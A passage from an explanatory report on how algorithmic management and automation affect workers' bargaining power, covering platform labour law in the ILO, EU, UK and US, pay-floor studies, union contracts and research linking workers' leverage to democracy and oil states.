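- review automated decisions that withhold money owed or close an account, if the worker asks, with "appropriate human involvement"

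Platforms may still let software set pay or close accounts, as long as workers can get an explanation and a review. The convention forbids closing an account for discriminatory or otherwise unlawful reasons, but this adds little protection in countries whose law allows dismissal for almost any reason.

Under the ILO convention, only employees get a right to the minimum wage. Governments only have to consider one for the self-employed, so much depends on who counts as an employee. The convention tells countries to decide this mainly by the facts of the work. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that it does not presume that platform workers are employees, though some had expected it to. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that the wording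 leaves countries free to add such a presumption.

Delegates adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Only the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy. Eleven others abstained, including Britain, Germany and India.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after two have done so, in June 2027 at the earliest. Most of the research on algorithmic management comes from the United States and Britain, neither of which supported the convention. It also covers only platforms, so an Amazon warehouse worker would gain nothing from it. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that platforms made algorithmic management more visible, but that workers at other companies face its risks too.

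### Europe's rules on status and algorithms

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further: if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include the platform's use of software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Closer control makes it easier for workers to claim an employee's rights, so a platform that wants to avoid an employer's duties has a reason to loosen its control.

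The directive leaves each country to define direction and control. The presumption does not automatically apply in tax or social security cases, and for existing contracts it covers only the period from December 2, 2026.

The directive's rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data on them when they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will join a union. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms must also disclose the main factors behind automated decisions, how much weight each has, and how a worker's own data or behavior influences those decisions. This covers decisions about pay for individual jobs, so disclosure could show whether the pay Uber offers a driver depends on what she has accepted before, which Dubal could not determine.

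Some of these rules address the sources of leverage. Workers can have their ratings sent to another company, which could give them better options if they leave, though a rival might ignore the ratings. The ban on processing private conversations makes it safer for them to organize. But none of the rules makes it harder for a platform to do without its workers.

Only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Europinione, *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma*, 2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that about ten more had finished consultations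 or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had complied in part.

More than four countries protect platform workers, because some had acted earlier. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Malta and Cyprus also had laws giving platform workers employee status.

Governments that missed the deadline risk fines. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) notes that the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a separate directive on whistleblowers. In late November, Germany was one of eight countries that had not even published a draft of the platform law. Some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform directive, and employers' groups have already asked for parts to be rewritten. Silvia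 Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections in other parts of labor law.

### What drivers gained from winning in court

In February 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that British Uber drivers were "workers" under existing law, a category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The judges looked at how Uber ran the service and gave little weight to the labels in its contracts. Uber set the fares, monitored how often drivers accepted trips, logged out those who refused too many, and used passengers' ratings to manage them. The features that Lee and colleagues had described as a substitute for a human boss helped the drivers prove that Uber controlled their work.

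The court also upheld a tribunal's finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, in their area and willing to take trips. But when Uber announced that it would pay at least the minimum wage, it counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. In the Oxford audit, that time made up about 53% of drivers' logged-in time after dynamic pricing began. At a minimum wage of £10 an hour, Uber would therefore guarantee only about £5.30 per logged-in hour. Most drivers earned far more than that before expenses, but the guarantee did not protect them against longer waits, which caused most of the fall in their pay.

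Winning the case also did not give drivers a say over fares, and Uber introduced dynamic pricing two years later. The ruling set a minimum for one part of the job and left the company free to change the rest.

Companies can also organize work so that it falls outside a ruling. In 2023, the same court held that Deliveroo riders had no right under European human rights law to have a union bargain for them, largely because their contracts let them send someone else to do a delivery. Deliveroo lost a case in Bologna, however, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Its system there had lowered riders' priority for shifts if they missed one they had booked, without checking whether they were ill or on strike. That ruling protected leverage directly, because riders have less reason to strike if they lose future shifts for it.

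### A human check on firing in California

California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act at the end of its 2026 session. The bill would ban employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire anyone. A human would have to review and corroborate any decision that rests mainly on software, and the employee could ask for the data behind it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* (2026). The bill covers public and private employers of any size, so unlike the European directive, it would apply to ordinary warehouses and shops.

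The state's union federation sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. It then went to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. He objected that the earlier bill required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Before he decided on the new bill, CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm that advises employers, wrote that the bill's requirements would apply from July 1, 2027 if he signed it.

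A human reviewer can correct mistakes, such as when a broken scanner makes someone look idle. But Amazon's managers already decide whether idle time leads to a warning, and the worker in Washington State still got one for 34 idle minutes. A manager who has to justify canceling a warning, but not letting it through, will probably cancel few. The right to see the data may do more for workers, because they can use the data to challenge both the software and the manager.

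### How platforms responded to pay floors

New York City has set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers since 2019. The original formula added 63.1 cents a mile and 28.7 cents a minute, then divided the total by 58%, the share of working time that drivers spent with passengers. The minimum for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes was therefore ($4.73 + $8.61) ÷ 0.58 = $23.

Dividing by this share makes companies pay for waiting time. If companies recruit so many drivers that each waits longer, the share falls and they have to pay more per trip. If drivers have passengers two-thirds of the time, the minimum for the same trip drops to about $20.

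The formula also gave companies a reason to keep drivers off the app. Drivers who cannot log in do not count as waiting, so locking them out raises the share of time that the others spend with passengers. Lyft and then Uber began restricting access in 2019, and in 2024 many drivers were locked out mid-shift. The city tightened its rules the following year.

The economists Dmitri Koustas, James Parrott and Michael Reich found in 2020 that the pay standard had raised drivers' pay. Parrott and Reich had helped to design the standard, which the city based on an earlier study of theirs. Even if average pay rose, drivers who could no longer work when they wanted to may have lost out. For someone who fits driving around childcare, a lockout takes away much of the flexibility that Chen and colleagues estimated to be so valuable.

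Seattle's result was more disappointing. In January 2024, the city began requiring delivery apps to pay at least 44 cents a minute and 74 cents a mile for each job, with a minimum of $5. The economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per delivery rose, but drivers who had relied heavily on this work made fewer deliveries, and their monthly earnings did not change. These drivers waited longer without pay and drove farther between jobs.

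If the law raises a driver's pay from $8 to $10 per delivery but her deliveries fall from ten to eight, she still earns $80. An and his co-authors attribute the result to better pay attracting more drivers to share the work, much as Hall and colleagues explained the effect of fare increases at Uber. The apps also added fees of about $5 to orders in Seattle, which probably reduced demand.

New York largely stopped issuing new ride-hailing licenses in 2018, so new drivers could not compete away the gains in the same way. Seattle set a price for each delivery but did not limit the number of drivers or require pay for waiting. The city's scheduling law worked better, perhaps because it charged employers for the last-minute changes it was meant to discourage.

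These results fit Bivens and Zipperer's view that institutions matter, but a single rule can leave the company many ways to respond. Uber controls pay, recruitment and access to the app, so a city that regulates one of these has to watch for changes in the others.

### What American unions have put in contracts

Union contracts can address these details workplace by workplace. In January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members about whether their contracts had any of six kinds of clause on monitoring or automated management. Of those members, 38% reported at least one, 42% did not know, and the remaining 20% or so said their contract had none. Among those who gave a definite answer, nearly two in three reported a clause.

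The most common clause, reported by 23% of members, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing the tools. Eighteen percent said their employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12% reported a right to correct that data. The other clauses in the survey limited what employers could collect, gave workers access to their data, or let them dispute decisions based on it. Most members who reported any clause had only one or two.

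These are members' impressions, which Hertel-Fernandez did not check against the contracts, so some members may have forgotten a clause or imagined one. A clause may also give members little influence, since about a quarter said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but disagreed that they had meaningful input into how technology was used.

Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have such a clause, according to their members. The gap remained after he adjusted for industry, union and members' characteristics. This is consistent with employers giving way when they fear losing labor, but well-organized unions may simply be better at both preparing for strikes and bargaining over technology. Unions that invited members to bargaining sessions had a similar advantage.

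Members with newer contracts were less likely to report having these clauses. Among members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Union protection has therefore not grown along with the use of monitoring, at least as members see it.

Employers also use the tools against unions. Surveys of organizers cited by Hertel-Fernandez found that employers used them to discourage organizing in 14% of union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. A contract can limit such uses only if workers first form a union.

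None of the six clauses deals directly with the replacement of workers. A union could win all of them and still have no say over whether the firm uses its members' recorded calls to train software that answers the phone. A limit on what the firm collects could help, but only if it covered the recordings that developers need.

### Why worker representation can lead to more monitoring

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 21,000 European workplaces. It found that those with employee representation, such as a works council, were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance, although one might expect workers with a voice to keep monitoring out.

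Large, modern firms could be more likely to have both worker representation and monitoring, so representation might not be the cause. To test this, the economists used laws that give workers a right to representation only in workplaces above a certain size. If the threshold is 50 employees, a workplace with 51 is probably much like one with 49, except that its workers have this right. When the economists compared workplaces close to the thresholds, they again found more monitoring where workers had representation.

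Belloc and colleagues explain this with a model in which monitoring helps managers find faults in production and catch people who slack off, but workers who resent it may stop caring about the job. A works council makes monitoring more expensive to introduce and limits how managers can use the data. It also reassures workers that managers will respect those limits. If the reassurance matters enough, a firm with a council gains more from monitoring than a firm without one.

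Such limits could reduce the wage loss in the efficiency-wage example, where monitoring software cut the wage from $18,000 to $15,000. If a works council restricted how the employer could use the data for discipline, so that the rate of catching shirkers rose only to 1 instead of 2, the wage would be 10 + 4 + (4/1) × 0.5 = 16, or $16,000. The worker would lose $2,000 instead of $3,000, and she might also get a share of any gain from better-organized work.

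The survey dates from 2019 and records whether a workplace monitored performance, but not how harshly managers used the results, so it cannot show that workers came out ahead. But it gives a reason not to measure workers' leverage by how little monitoring they face, since representatives may accept monitoring in return for rules about its use, as a German works council can.

### How dockworkers bargained over automation

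American dockworkers bargained directly over being replaced by automation. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. They suspended the strike two days later, after employers offered to raise base pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The two sides postponed negotiating over automation.

The union and the employers settled their dispute in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed. The contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers could introduce more partly automated cranes, but they had to add jobs too. Union members approved the contract by a huge majority, and it lasts until September 2030.

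The bargaining example shows why a pay raise alone would not have protected them. Suppose a worker signs a six-year contract for $22 an hour at a time when the firm would make nothing without her. A year later, a machine lets the firm make $16 in that hour. The contract still guarantees her $22 for each hour she works, but the firm makes only $30 − $22 = $8 by employing her, so it would rather use the machine. She also needs a clause that stops the firm from replacing her with it. When the contract ends, the firm's $16 fallback will weaken her bargaining position, and in the formula her wage falls to $14.

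The ILA could win such a clause because machines had not yet made its members unnecessary. If employers use the years to 2030 to prepare for automation as far as the contract allows, the union may be weaker in the next round. High pay can also encourage employers to automate. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Giorgio Presidente, which found that labor-friendly institutions lead to more automation, especially in industries where firms have invested heavily in equipment they cannot easily use elsewhere. Ports are a clear example of such an industry.

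A union can also sell its consent to automation. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union let employers introduce machinery freely in return for about $5 million a year paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. Shipping containers later eliminated much of the manual loading and unloading. The dockworkers who remained kept a lot of leverage because the ports still could not run without them. An agreement like this gives workers a share of the gains from replacing them, but they have to make it while employers still need their consent.

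Politics as well as economic power influenced the 2024 port strike. US law allows a president to seek a court order suspending a strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety, and Joe Biden declined to seek one a month before an election. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union's position on automation. Few workers have allies like these, and a strike that stops ports attracts more political attention than one at a single warehouse.

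### Which remedies would survive if firms did not need labor

Most remedies combine economic and legal power, but they differ in what would happen if a firm could produce without its workers.

| Remedy | What makes it work | If the firm no longer needed labor |
|---|---|---|
| Strike or refusing orders | The firm loses output | It would lose little or nothing |
| Union contract | The threat of a strike, and courts that enforce the contract | Existing terms would last until the contract ended |
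| Works council rights | A law that requires employees' consent or consultation | The rights would remain, but for fewer and fewer employees |
| Pay floor or employee status | Legislators and courts | The law would remain, but it would apply to few people |
| Rights over personal data | Legislators and courts | Former workers could still use them while the firm held their data |
| Law requiring a human to do the job | Legislators and courts | The firm would have to keep hiring |

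Laws look more durable than strikes because they do not depend on the firm losing output. But most labor laws protect only people who have work. A pay floor raises what Uber must pay a driver for a trip, but it does not require Uber to offer her the trip if a robotaxi is available. It could make the robotaxi more attractive by raising the cost of a driver. The presumption of employment could have the same effect, since using robotaxis avoids disputes over drivers' employment status.

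Data rights might last longer, since someone who left a call center could still ask to see or delete recordings of her calls, depending on the law. But deleting them would not necessarily remove what a system had already learned from them, and one person's recordings are rarely essential. Collective ownership of the data would help more, but only while firms still needed new records or permission to use old ones.

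Legislators can also require firms to employ workers whom the firms no longer need for production. In 2023, California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Had it become law, truckers could still have stopped deliveries by staying home, because the trucks could not legally have run without them. Their leverage would have depended on legislators keeping the rule.

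## Does losing leverage at work mean losing it as a citizen?

If people lost their influence over legislators along with their jobs, the protections they had won by law would be little safer than those won by striking. Drago and Laine expect people to lose both. The workplace studies cannot show whether this is right because they follow people only at work, and an Uber driver whose hourly pay has fallen by 14% still has the same vote.

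### Why a state might need its people

The argument that links work to politics has three steps:

1. States need people to pay taxes, to do the work that keeps the economy going, and to serve in the army.
2. Because rulers need people for these things, people can make political demands.
3. AI could take over the work and much of the fighting, and people's demands would then carry less weight.

*The Intelligence Curse* supports the military part with an example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective, but bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have them. Iron let rulers arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. However, many ancient emperors commanded mass armies with iron weapons and gave the soldiers no say in government. Needing many soldiers may make a ruler more careful with them, but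 it does not by itself give them rights.

The tax part is easier to put into numbers. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of national income:

maximum labor tax revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Suppose ε is 0.5. If capital gets 40% of income, the government can raise at most 0.6/1.3, or 46% of national income, by taxing labor. If AI pushes capital's share to 90%, that maximum falls to 0.1/1.05, or about 10%.

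The outcome depends on whether the government can tax the owners of AI instead. If it can't, it will be short of money and still need whatever its people can pay, but if it can, it may be rich and have less reason to care whether they work. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine would take a much higher figure as a sign that the curse had begun.

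### Workers who could stop production

Research on the history of democracy has tested the second step, from being needed to having political weight. *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology, 2019) summarizes sociologist Adaner Usmani's research on why countries became democratic over the last 150 years. He argues that a state defers to the rich even when they hold no office, because its revenue depends on their investment. A rich person can withdraw money alone, but workers have to act together to disrupt the economy. This is easier in some jobs, such as those where workers have scarce skills or work in large groups in one place.

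Usmani measured workers' capacity to disrupt production by the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where labor movements have traditionally been strong. Using data from dozens of countries, he found that democracy improved as this share grew, other things being equal. The two most consistent explanations he found were workers' capacity for disruption and the decline of large landlords, who tended to oppose democracy.

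Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, recorded which social group dominated each major mass movement against a government from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements led by industrial workers than any other kind of movement, or no mass movement at all. The evidence for movements led by the urban middle class was weaker. Dahlum and colleagues think industrial workers did well because they could coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties.

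Workers might also be more willing to join a movement when a dictatorship is already failing, which would make their movements look more effective than they are. *Who Revolt*, a working paper from the same project, reports tests that allow for this and describes the result for industrial workers as particularly robust. These tests reduce the problem but cannot eliminate it.

Both studies support the claim that workers' leverage can turn into political rights, but they also show that being needed is not enough. Agricultural societies depended on peasants at least as much as industrial ones did on factory workers, yet peasant-led movements rarely brought democracy. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasants may have lacked either the power to change the regime or the motivation to make it democratic. If they lacked power, the reason was more likely scattered farms and weak organization than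 low demand for their labor.

Algorithmic management could therefore weaken workers politically even while firms still need them. Usmani's measure counts how many people work in industries such as transport, not how easily they can organize. If software keeps drivers from finding each other or helps a warehouse company defeat a union, a country's transport workers could have less capacity for disruption even if their number stays the same. None of the research on gig work or warehouses examines workers' political activity to see whether this has happened.

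The historical studies are also about how countries won democracy, and keeping it may require different things. Dahlum and colleagues contrast Egypt's 2011 uprising, led mainly by middle-class professionals, with Tunisia's, in which organized labor was part of a broader coalition that helped bring about a peaceful transition. Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and has since ruled largely unchecked, although the country still had a large union federation. In most rich democracies, by contrast, employment in manufacturing and mining has been shrinking for decades, and most of these countries are still democracies. In the newsletter *Democracy and Autocracy*, Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, who helped establish the link between labor movements and democracy, describe their book as being about "democracy in the industrial age".

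Votes can also bring benefits to people whose labor nobody needs. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because so many of them vote. But most other adults in these countries work, and their taxes pay for much of that spending. Pensioners' success therefore doesn't show what votes would achieve if hardly anyone's labor were needed.

### When landowners needed fewer workers

In farming, being needed has often made workers less free. A landowner who depends on cheap labor has reason to keep workers from leaving, voting for higher wages or getting an education. White landowners in the American South fiercely opposed both rights for former slaves and public spending that would have given workers other ways to earn a living.

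*Lord, Peasant … and Tractor* (2020) argues that machinery removed this motive. In 1961, California growers had 25 mechanical tomato harvesters. By 1967 they had 1,000, which harvested about 80% of the tomato acreage. Landowners who could farm with few people no longer had to control a large workforce, so they had less reason to oppose democracy, even if they thought no better of their workers than before.

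To test this, the paper compares the number of tractors per hectare of arable land with countries' democracy scores, mostly for 1960 to 2000. A large increase in tractors within a country, of one standard deviation, was associated with a rise of 16 points on a 100-point democracy scale. Adjusting for national income, democracy in neighboring countries and worldwide trends roughly halved that rise. With two other measures of democracy, the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for worldwide trends. The paper presents its evidence as suggestive and does not measure landowners' political views directly.

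If the explanation is right, it contradicts a simple version of the forecast, in which people lose political rights whenever the powerful stop needing their labor. The workers still lost leverage over their employers. In Malaysia, mechanization let landowners cut the up-front pay of the workers they kept and end the midday meal and the feast after the harvest. Many of the people who lost farm work found jobs in cities, where other employers needed them and they could join unions. If AI reduced the need for labor everywhere, displaced workers would not have that option.

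### Why some oil states look after their people

Oil states come closer to what Drago and Laine fear, because oil brings in revenue through the work of few citizens. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state lacks an incentive to care for them. Their account is hard to reconcile with what happened in Oman.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocrat for decades.

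| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

*Eibl and Hertog describe Oman's figures as child mortality and Equatorial Guinea's as infant mortality. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so if the measures do differ, the true gap is even wider.*

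The comparison somewhat favors Oman, whose government had much longer to build clinics. Oman has exported oil since the 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea began producing it on a large scale only in the 1990s. But even after more than a decade of large oil revenues, Equatorial Guinea had a higher death rate than its much poorer neighbors had on average.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. They expect rulers with oil to keep most of the money, because educating people earns them little and might create opponents. A ruler becomes generous when an organized movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government, as a left-wing rebellion did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Spending on schools and clinics can then draw people away from the movement, and oil can pay for both this and the army. Separatist movements do not have the same effect,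 because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own state.

They tested this on countries around the world, using similar states that faced no threat to estimate what would have happened in threatened states without one. Over the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in threatened oil states than in oil states without a threat. Health care and education were also less unequal. The results for primary school were mixed, and countries without oil showed no similar improvement.

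So even if the state doesn't need their taxes, people can win concessions by refusing to acquiesce. This is also leverage, but it is dangerous to use because they may face an army.

Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this research. The ruler would still have no economic incentive to invest in people, he could return to repression once the danger had passed, and AI could help him detect and defeat a revolt. Eibl and Hertog's evidence weakens the second objection, because they find lasting effects. They attribute these partly to the fact that benefits are hard to withdraw, since cuts give opponents something to rally around. Their evidence can't be used to assess the third objection, because none of the rulers they studied had such technology.

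### What Norway shows

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It has invested its oil money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and ranks second on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Drago and Laine credit its institutions. When Norway found oil, it was already a stable democracy with a capable, largely honest civil service and a press that scrutinized the government. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

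This should be encouraging for people in established democracies, but Norway's government still depends on its people's work. Drago and Laine list the country among states that earn most of their money from resources, yet by their own figures oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on their earnings. Norway therefore shows that citizens with good institutions can keep control of a large windfall, but not that they could do so if the state no longer depended on their work.

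### The dispute over the resource curse

In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed that oil harms democracy at all. They argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect, because poor government could both prevent a country from developing industries other than oil and keep it from becoming democratic. They used data from 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed differences between countries, and found no resource curse. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or seen no effect.

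Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s, but not about the years since. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often. When they counted as oil producers only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person, the difference was fivefold. The effect also held when they compared each country with itself over time.

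They also reject the count of 45 countries out of 53. Suppose oil states gain 10 points on a democracy scale while other states gain 40. The oil states have become more democratic, but oil may still have held them back. Haber and Menaldo looked only at the oil states, so they could not detect such an effect.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and rulers could use the income to keep taxes low and reward supporters. The timing fits this explanation, though other things changed around 1980, including a wave of democratization elsewhere.

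This means that a valuable resource may do little political harm until the government collects the revenue. AI revenue goes first to private companies, as oil revenue once did. A government that taxed it lightly would still need its citizens' taxes, but it might also come to depend on the companies. Usmani's argument about investors suggests that it would then follow the companies' wishes. The oil studies provide little evidence about that danger, because the oil companies in the earlier period were mostly foreign.

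### Oil states still need soldiers and clerks

The comparison with oil may also make the forecast look too mild, because oil replaces taxes but not the guards and officials a ruler needs. Even in Equatorial Guinea, where Eibl and Hertog describe a state that barely exists outside the security services, the president needs people to staff those services. They note that repression can fail because members of the security forces defect. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his neighbors, and a ruler who fears this has a reason to bargain.

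Drago and Laine expect AI and robots eventually to replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. A ruler with reliable autonomous weapons would have less to fear from a mutiny. Citizens could also lose the protection of officials who can ignore an unjust order, much as ride-hailing drivers lost the protection of human supervisors.

Oil can also run out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. Drago and Laine point out that Saudi Arabia has loosened some restrictions on women while trying to develop other industries. They think states with AI would have no such reason to diversify.

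These are reasons to expect a worse outcome than in oil states, but only if AI can do all this work. A state that automated its tax office but still relied on human soldiers would remain vulnerable to the pressure that Eibl and Hertog describe. The studies of oil states and labor movements cannot show whether or when a government could manage without human tax officials or soldiers.

### How platforms took their case to California's voters

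California's Proposition 22 shows how a dispute over algorithmic management can move into politics. A state law that took effect in January 2020 made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. That August, a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their California drivers as employees. The companies threatened to suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold.

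Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms had meanwhile put their own law on the November ballot. Proposition 22 exempted them from treating drivers as employees if they offered certain benefits, including pay of at least 120% of the minimum wage. The pay guarantee covered only the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, so waiting time was unpaid, as it later was for Uber drivers in Britain. The measure also barred the state legislature from amending it without a seven-eighths majority.

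The companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as their opponents, who were mostly unions. They also used their apps to message drivers and passengers about the measure, much as Amazon later used its work devices during the union vote in Bessemer. About 59% of voters approved the measure.

After losing in the legislature and in court, the companies could afford to write a new law and advertise it to the whole state. Their threat to suspend service also put more pressure on passengers and drivers than any individual driver could. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this kind of influence of wealth on law.

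But the companies could not impose the law themselves. Almost 10 million people voted for it, and the companies spent roughly $20 for each of those votes. Spending this much on persuasion suggests that they still depended on voters. They may also have promised benefits, which critics considered meager, to help win the vote.

The result doesn't show that money decided the vote. Some voters may have wanted cheap rides or believed that drivers preferred flexible hours, and Chen and colleagues' research suggests that many drivers did value that flexibility highly. Drivers were also a small minority of the electorate, and most of the people who outvoted them were ordinary citizens too, so drivers could lose the vote without citizens in general losing any influence.

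California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024, but in 2025 the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize while remaining contractors. Voters and legislators could strengthen or weaken the drivers' position, but they did so in an economy that ran on human work, where Uber still needed its drivers and the state still needed its taxpayers.
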